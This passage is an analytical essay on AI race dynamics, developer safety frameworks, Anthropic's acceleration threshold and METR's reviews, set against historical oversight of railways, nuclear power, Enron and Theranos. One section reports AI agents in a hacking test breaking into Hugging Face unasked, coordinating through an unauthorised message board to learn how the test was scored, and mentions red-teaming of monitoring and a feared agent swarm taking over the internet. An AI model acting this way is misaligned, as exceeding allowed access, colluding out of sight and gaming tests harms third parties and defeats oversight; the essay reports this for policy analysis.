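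chance of disaster = 1 − μ / (2e)

or zero if μ is at least 2e. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance is 50 per cent, even though both teams would be better off if neither cut corners. The underinvestment argument for data centres has the same structure, in that each company acts sensibly and all of them may end up worse off. The next table gives the chance of disaster in other cases, with μ still equal to 1:

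| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, adding teams generally makes disaster more likely, though it can help when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Knowing more about capabilities usually increases the danger, because a team that discovers it is behind has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

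The model is the clearest illustration of how a story could create danger even when the technology stays the same. Nobody can directly measure enmity, which is how bad it would be for a team to lose to a rival, so a lab's managers have to rely on some account of who their rivals are and what those rivals would do with powerful AI. When two teams know nothing about their capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50 per cent if they come to believe that losing would be as bad as a catastrophe rather than half as bad.

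These percentages come from a model that assumes a single winner, equal enmity between all teams, and precautions that only slow a team down, so they are not forecasts. In an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, commenters pointed out that some safety work also makes a product more useful, and suggested adding a regulator. The point about usefulness applies to much of what AI labs sell, since a business has little use for an agent that ignores its instructions. It applies less well to precautions against rare catastrophes, which customers may never notice.

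A regulator could lower the risk by fining any team that causes a disaster. If the fine is half of what success would have been worth, the chance of disaster in the case with two ignorant teams and full enmity falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. A fine works only if someone survives to collect it, so it is a better remedy for damaging accidents than for extinction.

### Whether a careful company should join

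Amodei argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic chose to join the competition, build carefully and make safety something companies compete on.

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent if a careful company stays out of the field. If the company enters, it has an even chance of leading, and under its leadership the risk would be only 10 per cent. Entering then reduces the overall risk to 15 per cent. But its entry may also make every developer hurry. If that haste adds 7 percentage points to the risk whoever leads, the overall risk is 22 per cent, which is higher than if the company had stayed out. Entering reduces the risk only if the haste adds less than 5 points.

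The best argument for joining the race is that a company at the frontier can do useful things it couldn't do from outside. Its researchers can study the most advanced models before anyone else has them. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. A successful lab can also show customers, competitors and governments that a company can take precautions and still succeed.

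Opponents can reply that the company is a poor judge of its own carefulness. Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in 2015 that if people were going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Five years later, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI more safely than they thought OpenAI would. Each departure may have been sensible, but together they turned a small field into a crowded one. In the racing model, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent if nobody knows their capability and enmity is 1. (The model gives all teams the same level of safety in that case, so it rules out a more careful team from the start.)

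Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so its effect on the overall risk is unknown, but there is some evidence on speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other labs. This suggests that a company founded to be careful is now accelerating faster than the field. Anthropic could still reduce the overall risk if it used its lead to make AI safer, and whether it does so depends largely on what it has promised to do with a lead.

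### What developers promise if a rival is careless

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The three best-known frameworks began with fairly firm rules, but by February 2026 all three developers had made some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later change |
|---|---|---|
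| Google DeepMind | May 2024: if safeguards aren't ready in time, put development or release on hold, or take other protective steps | February 2025: adopting the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| OpenAI | December 2023: release no model whose risk remains above "medium" after safeguards | April 2025: requirements may change if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
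| Anthropic | September 2023: pause if safeguards for the next level of danger aren't ready | February 2026: promise to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |

OpenAI's 2025 exception, which explained what it might do about a careless rival, came with conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI's 2018 charter had addressed a different case, promising to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI.

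Anthropic made the largest change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. But the 2023 policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. From 2024, a footnote also let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

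The 2026 rewrite turned this exception into the basis of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July version, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It promises to delay development or release in two situations:

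- It has a dangerously capable model or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead disappears.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

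Neither promise applies when the race is close and one competitor is careless. In the racing model, that is when developers have the strongest reason to cut corners. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but has not committed to it.

The company's own explanation is good evidence that the argument about rivals caused this change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Yet Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up a firm promise because of a future it considered likely.

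Anthropic had other reasons for the rewrite. The employee who led it explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, since around the time Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened their own rules. He also concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if its rivals did not. Commercial pressure probably played a part, but a company under such pressure could have made the same argument, so the documents can't show how much it mattered.

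Anthropic added some checks in exchange. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it thinks AI is creating high risk across the industry but wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve the report themselves, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it if the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk is important to the decision.

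These checks are useful because any developer can easily argue that its own contribution to the risk is small. Suppose five developers each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave 8 of the 10 points in place, so all five continue.

### Anthropic passes its own warning line

In November 2026 Anthropic reached a threshold that it had set as a warning about AI improving AI. Under its policy, this threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI to progress twice as fast as it would without much help from AI. The company must also find it plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase, and likely that progress will speed up further.

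Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, the combined improvement is 9-fold a year. Twice that rate is 81-fold a year, not 18-fold, because each year's improvement multiplies the last.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might notice a large acceleration only after it had happened. A week later it admitted that this had already occurred. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, it said that it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

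Relying on expectations is sensible for a warning system, because by the time test results show that progress has doubled, the faster research has already happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

METR had more access to Anthropic than anyone else outside the company. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and METR accepted no payment for the work. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is an argument about rivals. METR's estimate of a doubling is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to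 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests. According to Lorica, METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

METR also looked at whether Anthropic should have given the warning earlier. In its August risk report, Anthropic had described the acceleration as "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't, so the review isn't evidence that Anthropic hid a crossing. The disagreement shows that a threshold can be so hard to measure that people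 with the same data reach different conclusions about whether a company has passed it.

Anthropic's obligations after passing the threshold are better evidence of its risk tolerance. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold for dramatically faster progress, and the company had promised not to continue without adequate safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, it plans to record all critical work on its models and use AI to search the records for problems. It also plans ambitious security research, tests of how its models behave, and reports that outside experts will review. These measures are substantial, but none requires Anthropic to stop if they prove inadequate. Its promise to delay while it has a clear lead would probably not apply either, since Amodei believes AI has begun to improve AI across the industry.

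The same event is also good for Anthropic's business, since the company's plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, depends on AI improving AI. Its managers therefore have to treat the plan's success as a safety warning.

### Slowing down, but only with others

Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow the pace at which it improves its models, while METR was still gathering evidence of how fast Anthropic was moving. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, put the two facts side by side. He proposed three steps:

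| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | Anthropic commits to this alone and wants governments to require it of others |
| Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress | Developers in democratic countries, with help from their governments |
| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate | Governments worldwide |

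Amodei wrote that slowing down would mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are safe, not halting training. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that Anthropic will accept evaluators even if other developers do not, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

This position is consistent with the racing model. A team that becomes more careful on its own makes its own success safer but makes a less careful rival more likely to win, whereas a joint agreement to be more careful helps everyone. Evaluators could make such an agreement easier to enforce. They might also spread information about who is ahead, which makes the race more dangerous in the model, so it matters that Amodei wants them to check safety practices and report incidents rather than publish capabilities.

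However, a promise to slow down "only with others" can also be an excuse for doing nothing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but objects to letting the head of the leading company decide how fast the race should go. A speed limit could protect a leader from challengers. Karpf also reports that Altman and Musk responded favourably to the proposal. If the heads of three leading developers want to slow down, the obstacles must lie partly in competition law, distrust and fear of China. A company that sincerely wants to slow down should then want the government to remove those obstacles.

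Anthropic could also slow down a little on its own without letting a rival win. A company with a lead of several months could use some of it for safety and still be ahead, though the racing model assumes that a small delay can decide the race. Even a small slowdown would be costly for Anthropic, because it needs fast growth to pay for its computing contracts.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

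Amodei said he changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing part in building AI and an incident in July 2026. During a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it.

An August investigation by METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, seemingly mainly to learn how the test was scored. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same attitude could have caused a catastrophe. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over much of the internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. METR's findings don't establish that forecast.

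OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and tightened its monitoring. When METR and Redwood Research began testing its internal monitoring system, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). OpenAI wrote the same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The outside testing may have prompted this change as much as the break-in did.

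Better monitoring reduces the danger but doesn't by itself lower a company's tolerance for it. A company lowers its tolerance when it says it will refuse a risk it would have accepted before. OpenAI's new monitoring doesn't include such a statement. Amodei came closer by asking the whole industry to slow down and promising to let evaluators in. But he did not restore Anthropic's old commitment to pause on its own, and Zinner found no newer version of the policy on the company's website in mid-November.

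California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. METR's account of what the agents did doesn't settle it, because the state would also have to show what OpenAI should have expected and done beforehand.

The lawsuit could still affect the industry's risk tolerance. In the racing model with a penalty, a team becomes more careful because it is penalized for a disaster it causes but not for one its rival causes. A judgment against OpenAI would work in much the same way, and every other developer would have to allow for a similar case. Unlike a promise to slow down together, the threat of a lawsuit doesn't depend on what competitors do.

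### Why there are frameworks to weaken

Arguments about danger have also made developers more cautious. None of these companies had to publish a safety framework in 2023, and customers were not asking for one. Anthropic published the first that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind the next May. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Governments encouraged them, but in response to the same warnings about catastrophic AI.

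Arguments about mission have influenced at least some decisions. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. As its policy required, it released the model with stronger protection against theft and with filters that block dangerous answers. Such filters cost money and sometimes reject harmless questions, so a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to add them that early.

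The order of events also supports Amodei's hope that developers can compete on safety. Competitors adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and some of the frameworks' rules later became law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A careful company that had stayed out of the race might have had less influence on these laws, though researchers and campaigners outside the labs had proposed similar rules.

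Competitors can copy weaker promises too. Anthropic added its footnote about competitors in 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their rules conditional in 2025, and Anthropic went further than either in 2026. Laws can limit this only if they govern what developers promise. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and lets California fine them for breaking it, but the developers write the framework themselves and may revise it. A developer that fears a fine has a reason to promise less. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by putting its legal obligations in a separate document, so the more ambitious goals in its own policy remain voluntary.

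## Oversight and safety during earlier booms

A government can also check a new technology itself instead of leaving companies to write their own safety rules. Britain began inspecting railways in 1840, a few years before its great railway boom, and the United States has licensed commercial nuclear reactors since the 1950s. At Enron and Theranos, two American companies that collapsed after frauds, the directors were largely responsible for checking the managers. At both companies, the directors had received warnings or could have found them by asking.

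### Railway inspectors and a flood of bills

The first railway inspectors worked for the Board of Trade, a government department. Companies had to give the Board a month's notice before opening a line, according to the LMS Society, a group of railway historians. From 1842, if an inspector reported that unfinished track or a shortage of staff would endanger passengers, the Board could postpone the opening for up to a month at a time until the line was safe. Under the *Railway Regulation Act, 1842*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, a company that opened anyway owed £20 for each day it stayed open, which would be a tenth of the revenue of a line that took £200 a day in fares.

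Inspectors could do much less once a line was running. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, let them investigate accidents but denied them "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". For years they recommended better brakes but could not order companies to fit them. In June 1889, carriages ran away down a hill near Armagh in Ireland, and 80 people died. Parliament made continuous automatic brakes compulsory only after that accident, according to the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's present rail regulator.

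Officials also tried to judge which railways the country needed. In 1844 the House of Commons asked the Board of Trade to report on every proposed line before Parliament considered it. Lord Dalhousie and four colleagues took on the work and received papers at a rate of 9,000 a year. Critics accused them of deciding in secret, letting speculators learn their decisions early and favouring companies in which they held shares. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Dalhousie replied in February 1845 that none of the five owned railway shares. One had sold his three months before the group began examining schemes. Dalhousie also stressed that the group's reports were only advice.

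The government ended the experiment that July, a month before railway shares peaked. In Hansard's *Railways and the Board of Trade*, Dalhousie defends the group's record on 247 schemes. By his count, the Commons had decided 151 of them and directly reversed the group's opinion in only six, though some of his other figures don't add up. Parliament gave up advice it had usually followed. But the officials might not have prevented the boom even if they had carried on, because their task was to compare rival lines and look for public objections to each one, not to ask whether Britain could afford them all.

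By the end of November 1845, promoters had deposited more than 800 railway plans with the Board of Trade. In an April 1846 speech recorded in Hansard, Dalhousie recalled that members of Parliament had thought 248 bills unmanageable earlier in 1845. A Commons committee still decided not to choose among the new bills or limit them. Dalhousie agreed that it was wrong in principle to interfere with the free movement of capital, but he pointed out that railway companies were asking Parliament for special powers that ordinary investors didn't need. This belief in investors' freedom gave Parliament a reason not to add up the total cost.

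A committee of five members heard the evidence on each group of bills. Members could not judge a railway if they or their constituents had an interest in it, but they could still trade favors. A member from Yorkshire might approve a line in Cornwall in return for a Cornish member's approval of a line in Yorkshire. *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) estimates that such trades accounted for nearly a quarter of the bills that passed. It infers the trades from patterns in the decisions, since nobody wrote the bargains down. The railways that benefited were worth less on the stock market than others.

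By the spring of 1846 many shareholders wanted to abandon their railways, but if a company had not yet received its Act, a single objector could stop it from closing down and returning the deposits. Dalhousie described one company that had spent only £10,000 of its £100,000 and couldn't give back the rest. The government proposed to let a majority of shareholders decide, which was easier for ministers than telling people not to invest had been.

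### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to famine and much longer lives. His phrase about electricity later came to stand for the nuclear industry's broken promises, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter* shows that power companies disliked it from the start. One company president called it "a myth", because fuel was only a small part of a customer's bill. Strauss had also said that he was speaking for himself, so his speech is poor evidence that a utopian story persuaded companies to build reactors.

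Fear of losing a race had more influence on the government. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray warned that other countries would turn to the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race". The following year, Congress told the AEC to promote commercial reactors and protect the public from their hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) concludes that one agency could not do both jobs well. Another commissioner, Willard Libby, thought the great danger was that unnecessary regulation would destroy the industry before it could get started.

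The conflict became obvious in 1956, when a group of power companies wanted to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the agency was still considering the permit, Strauss told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commissioners approved construction three to one, expecting to resolve the safety questions before the reactor started. They also refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, though nobody was hurt.

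The AEC acknowledged that a disaster was possible. In 1957 its Brookhaven laboratory estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant it was building unless the government helped. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which provided another $500 million and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily. The combined sum would have covered about 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case, and victims would have received more only if Congress voted for it.

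The Act also improved oversight. Anderson used it to make the AEC publish its safety advisers' reports and hold public hearings on reactors. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

Then orders for reactors surged. Between 1965 and 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 per cent and its regulatory staff by about 50 per cent, so each employee had nearly five times as much to do. Companies were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts but had experience of running only reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. If the fuel in such a large reactor melted, it might break through the containment building, so safety came to depend on emergency cooling.

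In tests of emergency cooling in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model reactor. The model's core was only 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet in a power plant, so the tests didn't prove that real cooling systems would fail. But the AEC had diverted money from this kind of research to developing more advanced reactors. It also tried to keep the results from the public and from the congressional committee that supervised it, partly because the news might weaken support for the advanced reactors.

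Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in January 1975, while a separate agency took over research and development. This removed the formal conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. But after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator.

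### What Enron's directors approved

Enron, a pipeline company that became famous for trading energy contracts, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Thousands of its employees lost their jobs and much of their retirement savings. The directors said that managers and auditors had hidden the problems from them. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, rejects this defence because the directors had known about and approved much of what went wrong.

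In June 1999 Enron's directors met by telephone to consider a request from Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, to run a private fund that would do business with Enron. He would have an interest on both sides of each deal, which Enron's code of conduct forbade. The directors waived the rule, and did so twice more for later funds. In the first deal, the fund was to protect Enron against a fall in the price of a technology share "at no cost to Enron", and also pay Enron $50 million. The directors approved it with little debate. A month earlier, an accountant at Andersen, Enron's auditor, had asked a colleague why any director in his right mind would agree to such a scheme. The funds later made hundreds of millions of dollars at Enron's expense.

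Andersen had already warned the directors' audit committee that February that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits", according to the lawyer for an accountant who was there. The committee's chairman, a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, did not remember those words and said Andersen had usually sounded comfortable. By October 2000 the directors had a presentation showing that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion of assets were held in affiliated companies outside its accounts. Apparently none of the directors asked how revenue had jumped from $40 billion to $100 billion in a year.

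Enron's reputation as an innovator made strange transactions look like progress. One director told investigators that the company's accounting was "leading edge" rather than aggressive. The directors also had little chance to hear another view. The full board normally met five times a year, for an hour or two each time, and did not regularly meet without managers. Each director was paid about $350,000 a year, more than twice the average at large American companies.

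The Harvard economist Michael Jensen, in *Agency Costs of Overvalued Equity*, explains how managers can commit fraud without planning to. If a company's shares are greatly overvalued, it can't earn enough to justify the price except by luck. Managers who want to keep the price up will run out of good projects and take on riskier ones, and they may eventually falsify the accounts. A chief executive who asked the board to help bring the price down would probably lose his job.

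Jensen guesses that Enron was really worth about $30 billion when its shares peaked at $70 billion. Suppose its managers could have taken a gamble that had a one in five chance of making the business worth $70 billion and would otherwise leave it worth $10 billion. On average the company would be worth $22 billion afterwards, so the gamble would destroy $8 billion. But it would be the only way to justify the share price, whereas running the $30 billion business well would guarantee that the shares fell.

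Jensen cites some broader evidence for the theory. In a survey of 401 finance chiefs, about 80 per cent said their companies might delay spending on areas such as research or maintenance to meet a profit target. In a study of takeovers from 1998 to 2001, the buyers' shares lost a total of $240 billion around the announcements, and the companies that made the worst deals had unusually high valuations. He admits that these companies' earlier takeovers may have created real value.

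The theory applies to an AI developer only if its shares are heavily overvalued, which is hard to know in advance. Damodaran valued Anthropic at almost exactly its offer price. If growth disappointed and managers still tried to defend the share price, they would be tempted to delay spending on safety research, because customers would not notice that quarter.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. Chief executives must now personally certify their companies' accounts, and auditors can't sell most consulting services to companies they audit, as Andersen had done at Enron. Enron's former directors settled with shareholders in 2005 for $168 million, including $13 million that ten of them paid from their own money.

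### Theranos and its famous directors

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. She spoke of a world in which nobody would have to "say goodbye too soon". By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Its directors included the former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and the retired general James Mattis. One director was a former heart surgeon, but none had made a career in laboratory testing.

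Theranos's earlier directors had come close to stopping Elizabeth Holmes. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou recounts how the director Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, noticed in 2007 that the company kept missing its revenue forecasts. He asked to see the contracts behind the forecasts, didn't get them, and left the board. In 2008 two executives told the remaining directors that the forecasts were exaggerated. The directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she changed their minds in about two hours, and both executives soon lost their jobs. Holmes later gave her own shares 100 votes each, which gave her more than 99 per cent of the votes.

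Shultz's grandson, Tyler Shultz, worked in the laboratory and had seen the company's machines fail quality checks. He told his grandfather in 2014, but Shultz believed Holmes. Theranos treated its methods as trade secrets that larger competitors wanted to steal, and its lawyers pursued Tyler Shultz when they suspected him of talking to Carreyrou. The mission made secrecy easier to defend, since anyone who helped a competitor could seem to be delaying a technology that would save lives.

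Theranos's own machines ran only about a dozen of the more than 200 tests it sold, and ordinary commercial equipment ran the rest. Mattis testified in 2021 that he hadn't known the company relied on other manufacturers' machines. A director without a medical degree could have found out by asking for a list of which machine ran each test, or by having a hospital laboratory test blood from the same patients and comparing the results.

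Public regulation also had a gap, because the US Food and Drug Administration generally did not require approval for tests that a laboratory developed and used itself. Other officials inspected laboratories, but Carreyrou reports that Theranos staff kept an inspector away from the room with the company's own machines in 2013. After Carreyrou published his first articles in October 2015, inspectors found failings that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos cancelled two years of results from its machines. In 2017 it agreed to refund $4.65 million to about 176,000 customers in Arizona, or about $26 each. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022 but acquitted her of defrauding patients. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration adopted a rule to close the gap, but a federal judge struck it down the next year.

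### How AI developers compare

| | Expertise | Independence | Secrecy | Public regulation | Who could be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Engineers inspected lines, politicians chose them | Members couldn't judge their own interests but could trade votes | Officials assessed schemes in private | Inspection before opening | Passengers and shareholders |
| Nuclear power | Strong | The same agency promoted and regulated | The AEC withheld reports and test results | Licences to build and to operate | People living near reactors |
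| Enron | Strong in finance | Well-paid directors relied on managers | Affiliated companies hid debts | Accounting rules and an outside audit | Employees, shareholders and lenders |
| Theranos | Weak | The founder controlled the votes | Trade secrets | Laboratory inspections, but no approval for most tests | Patients and investors |
| AI developers | Strong among staff, uneven on boards | Companies judge their own models and choose what outsiders see | Unreleased models and redacted evidence | Published safety rules, but no American licence | Potentially anyone |

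Expertise alone does not ensure good oversight. Unlike Theranos's directors, who knew little about blood tests, Enron's knew a great deal about finance, yet they still approved the deals. Putting more AI researchers on a developer's board would help mainly if they could question staff and see test results that managers had not selected for them.

Like the old Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), an AI developer both promotes a technology and judges whether it is safe. Congress split the AEC in two, but a company can't separate its safety staff so completely, because they work for the same chief executive as their colleagues and often own shares in the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are more independent, but they still need the company's permission to see the evidence.

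Anthropic held back information relevant to safety when it redacted parts of METR's report, as the AEC did with the cooling tests. But Anthropic's fear of helping competitors is a better reason than the AEC's wish to protect a favourite reactor programme. METR had also read the redacted material, whereas the AEC at first did not inform even its congressional supervisors.

American regulators have less direct power over AI models than Victorian inspectors had over new railways. Developers don't need federal or state approval to release a model. California's SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI takes in every ten minutes. A lawsuit could cost a developer far more, but bankruptcy would limit compensation much as the Price-Anderson Act did, and victims would not have a $500 million government fund to draw on.

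These four cases are famous partly because oversight failed in them, so they can't show how often it fails. The Senate rarely investigates when boards or inspectors prevent a disaster. The nuclear safety record is also better than the AEC's conduct might suggest. No American commercial reactor has had an accident anything like the one Brookhaven described, and the containment building at Three Mile Island held.

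The comparison with Enron and Theranos is weaker still because both companies lied about their business. Enron disguised its debts, and Theranos sold tests that its machines could not perform reliably. Nothing comparable has come to light at the leading AI developers. Millions of people use their models every day and can see that they work. But they can't check in the same way whether an unreleased model is dangerous, so honest sales figures are little reassurance about safety.

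AI developers also publish many of their own warnings, whereas Enron's investors never saw Andersen's private ratings and Theranos threatened people who spoke out. Publication lets governments, customers and researchers act even if a company's directors don't. But it doesn't guarantee the directors will act. Andersen told Enron's audit committee about high-risk accounting once or twice a year from 1999 to 2001, and no member asked for a second opinion after the first of those warnings.
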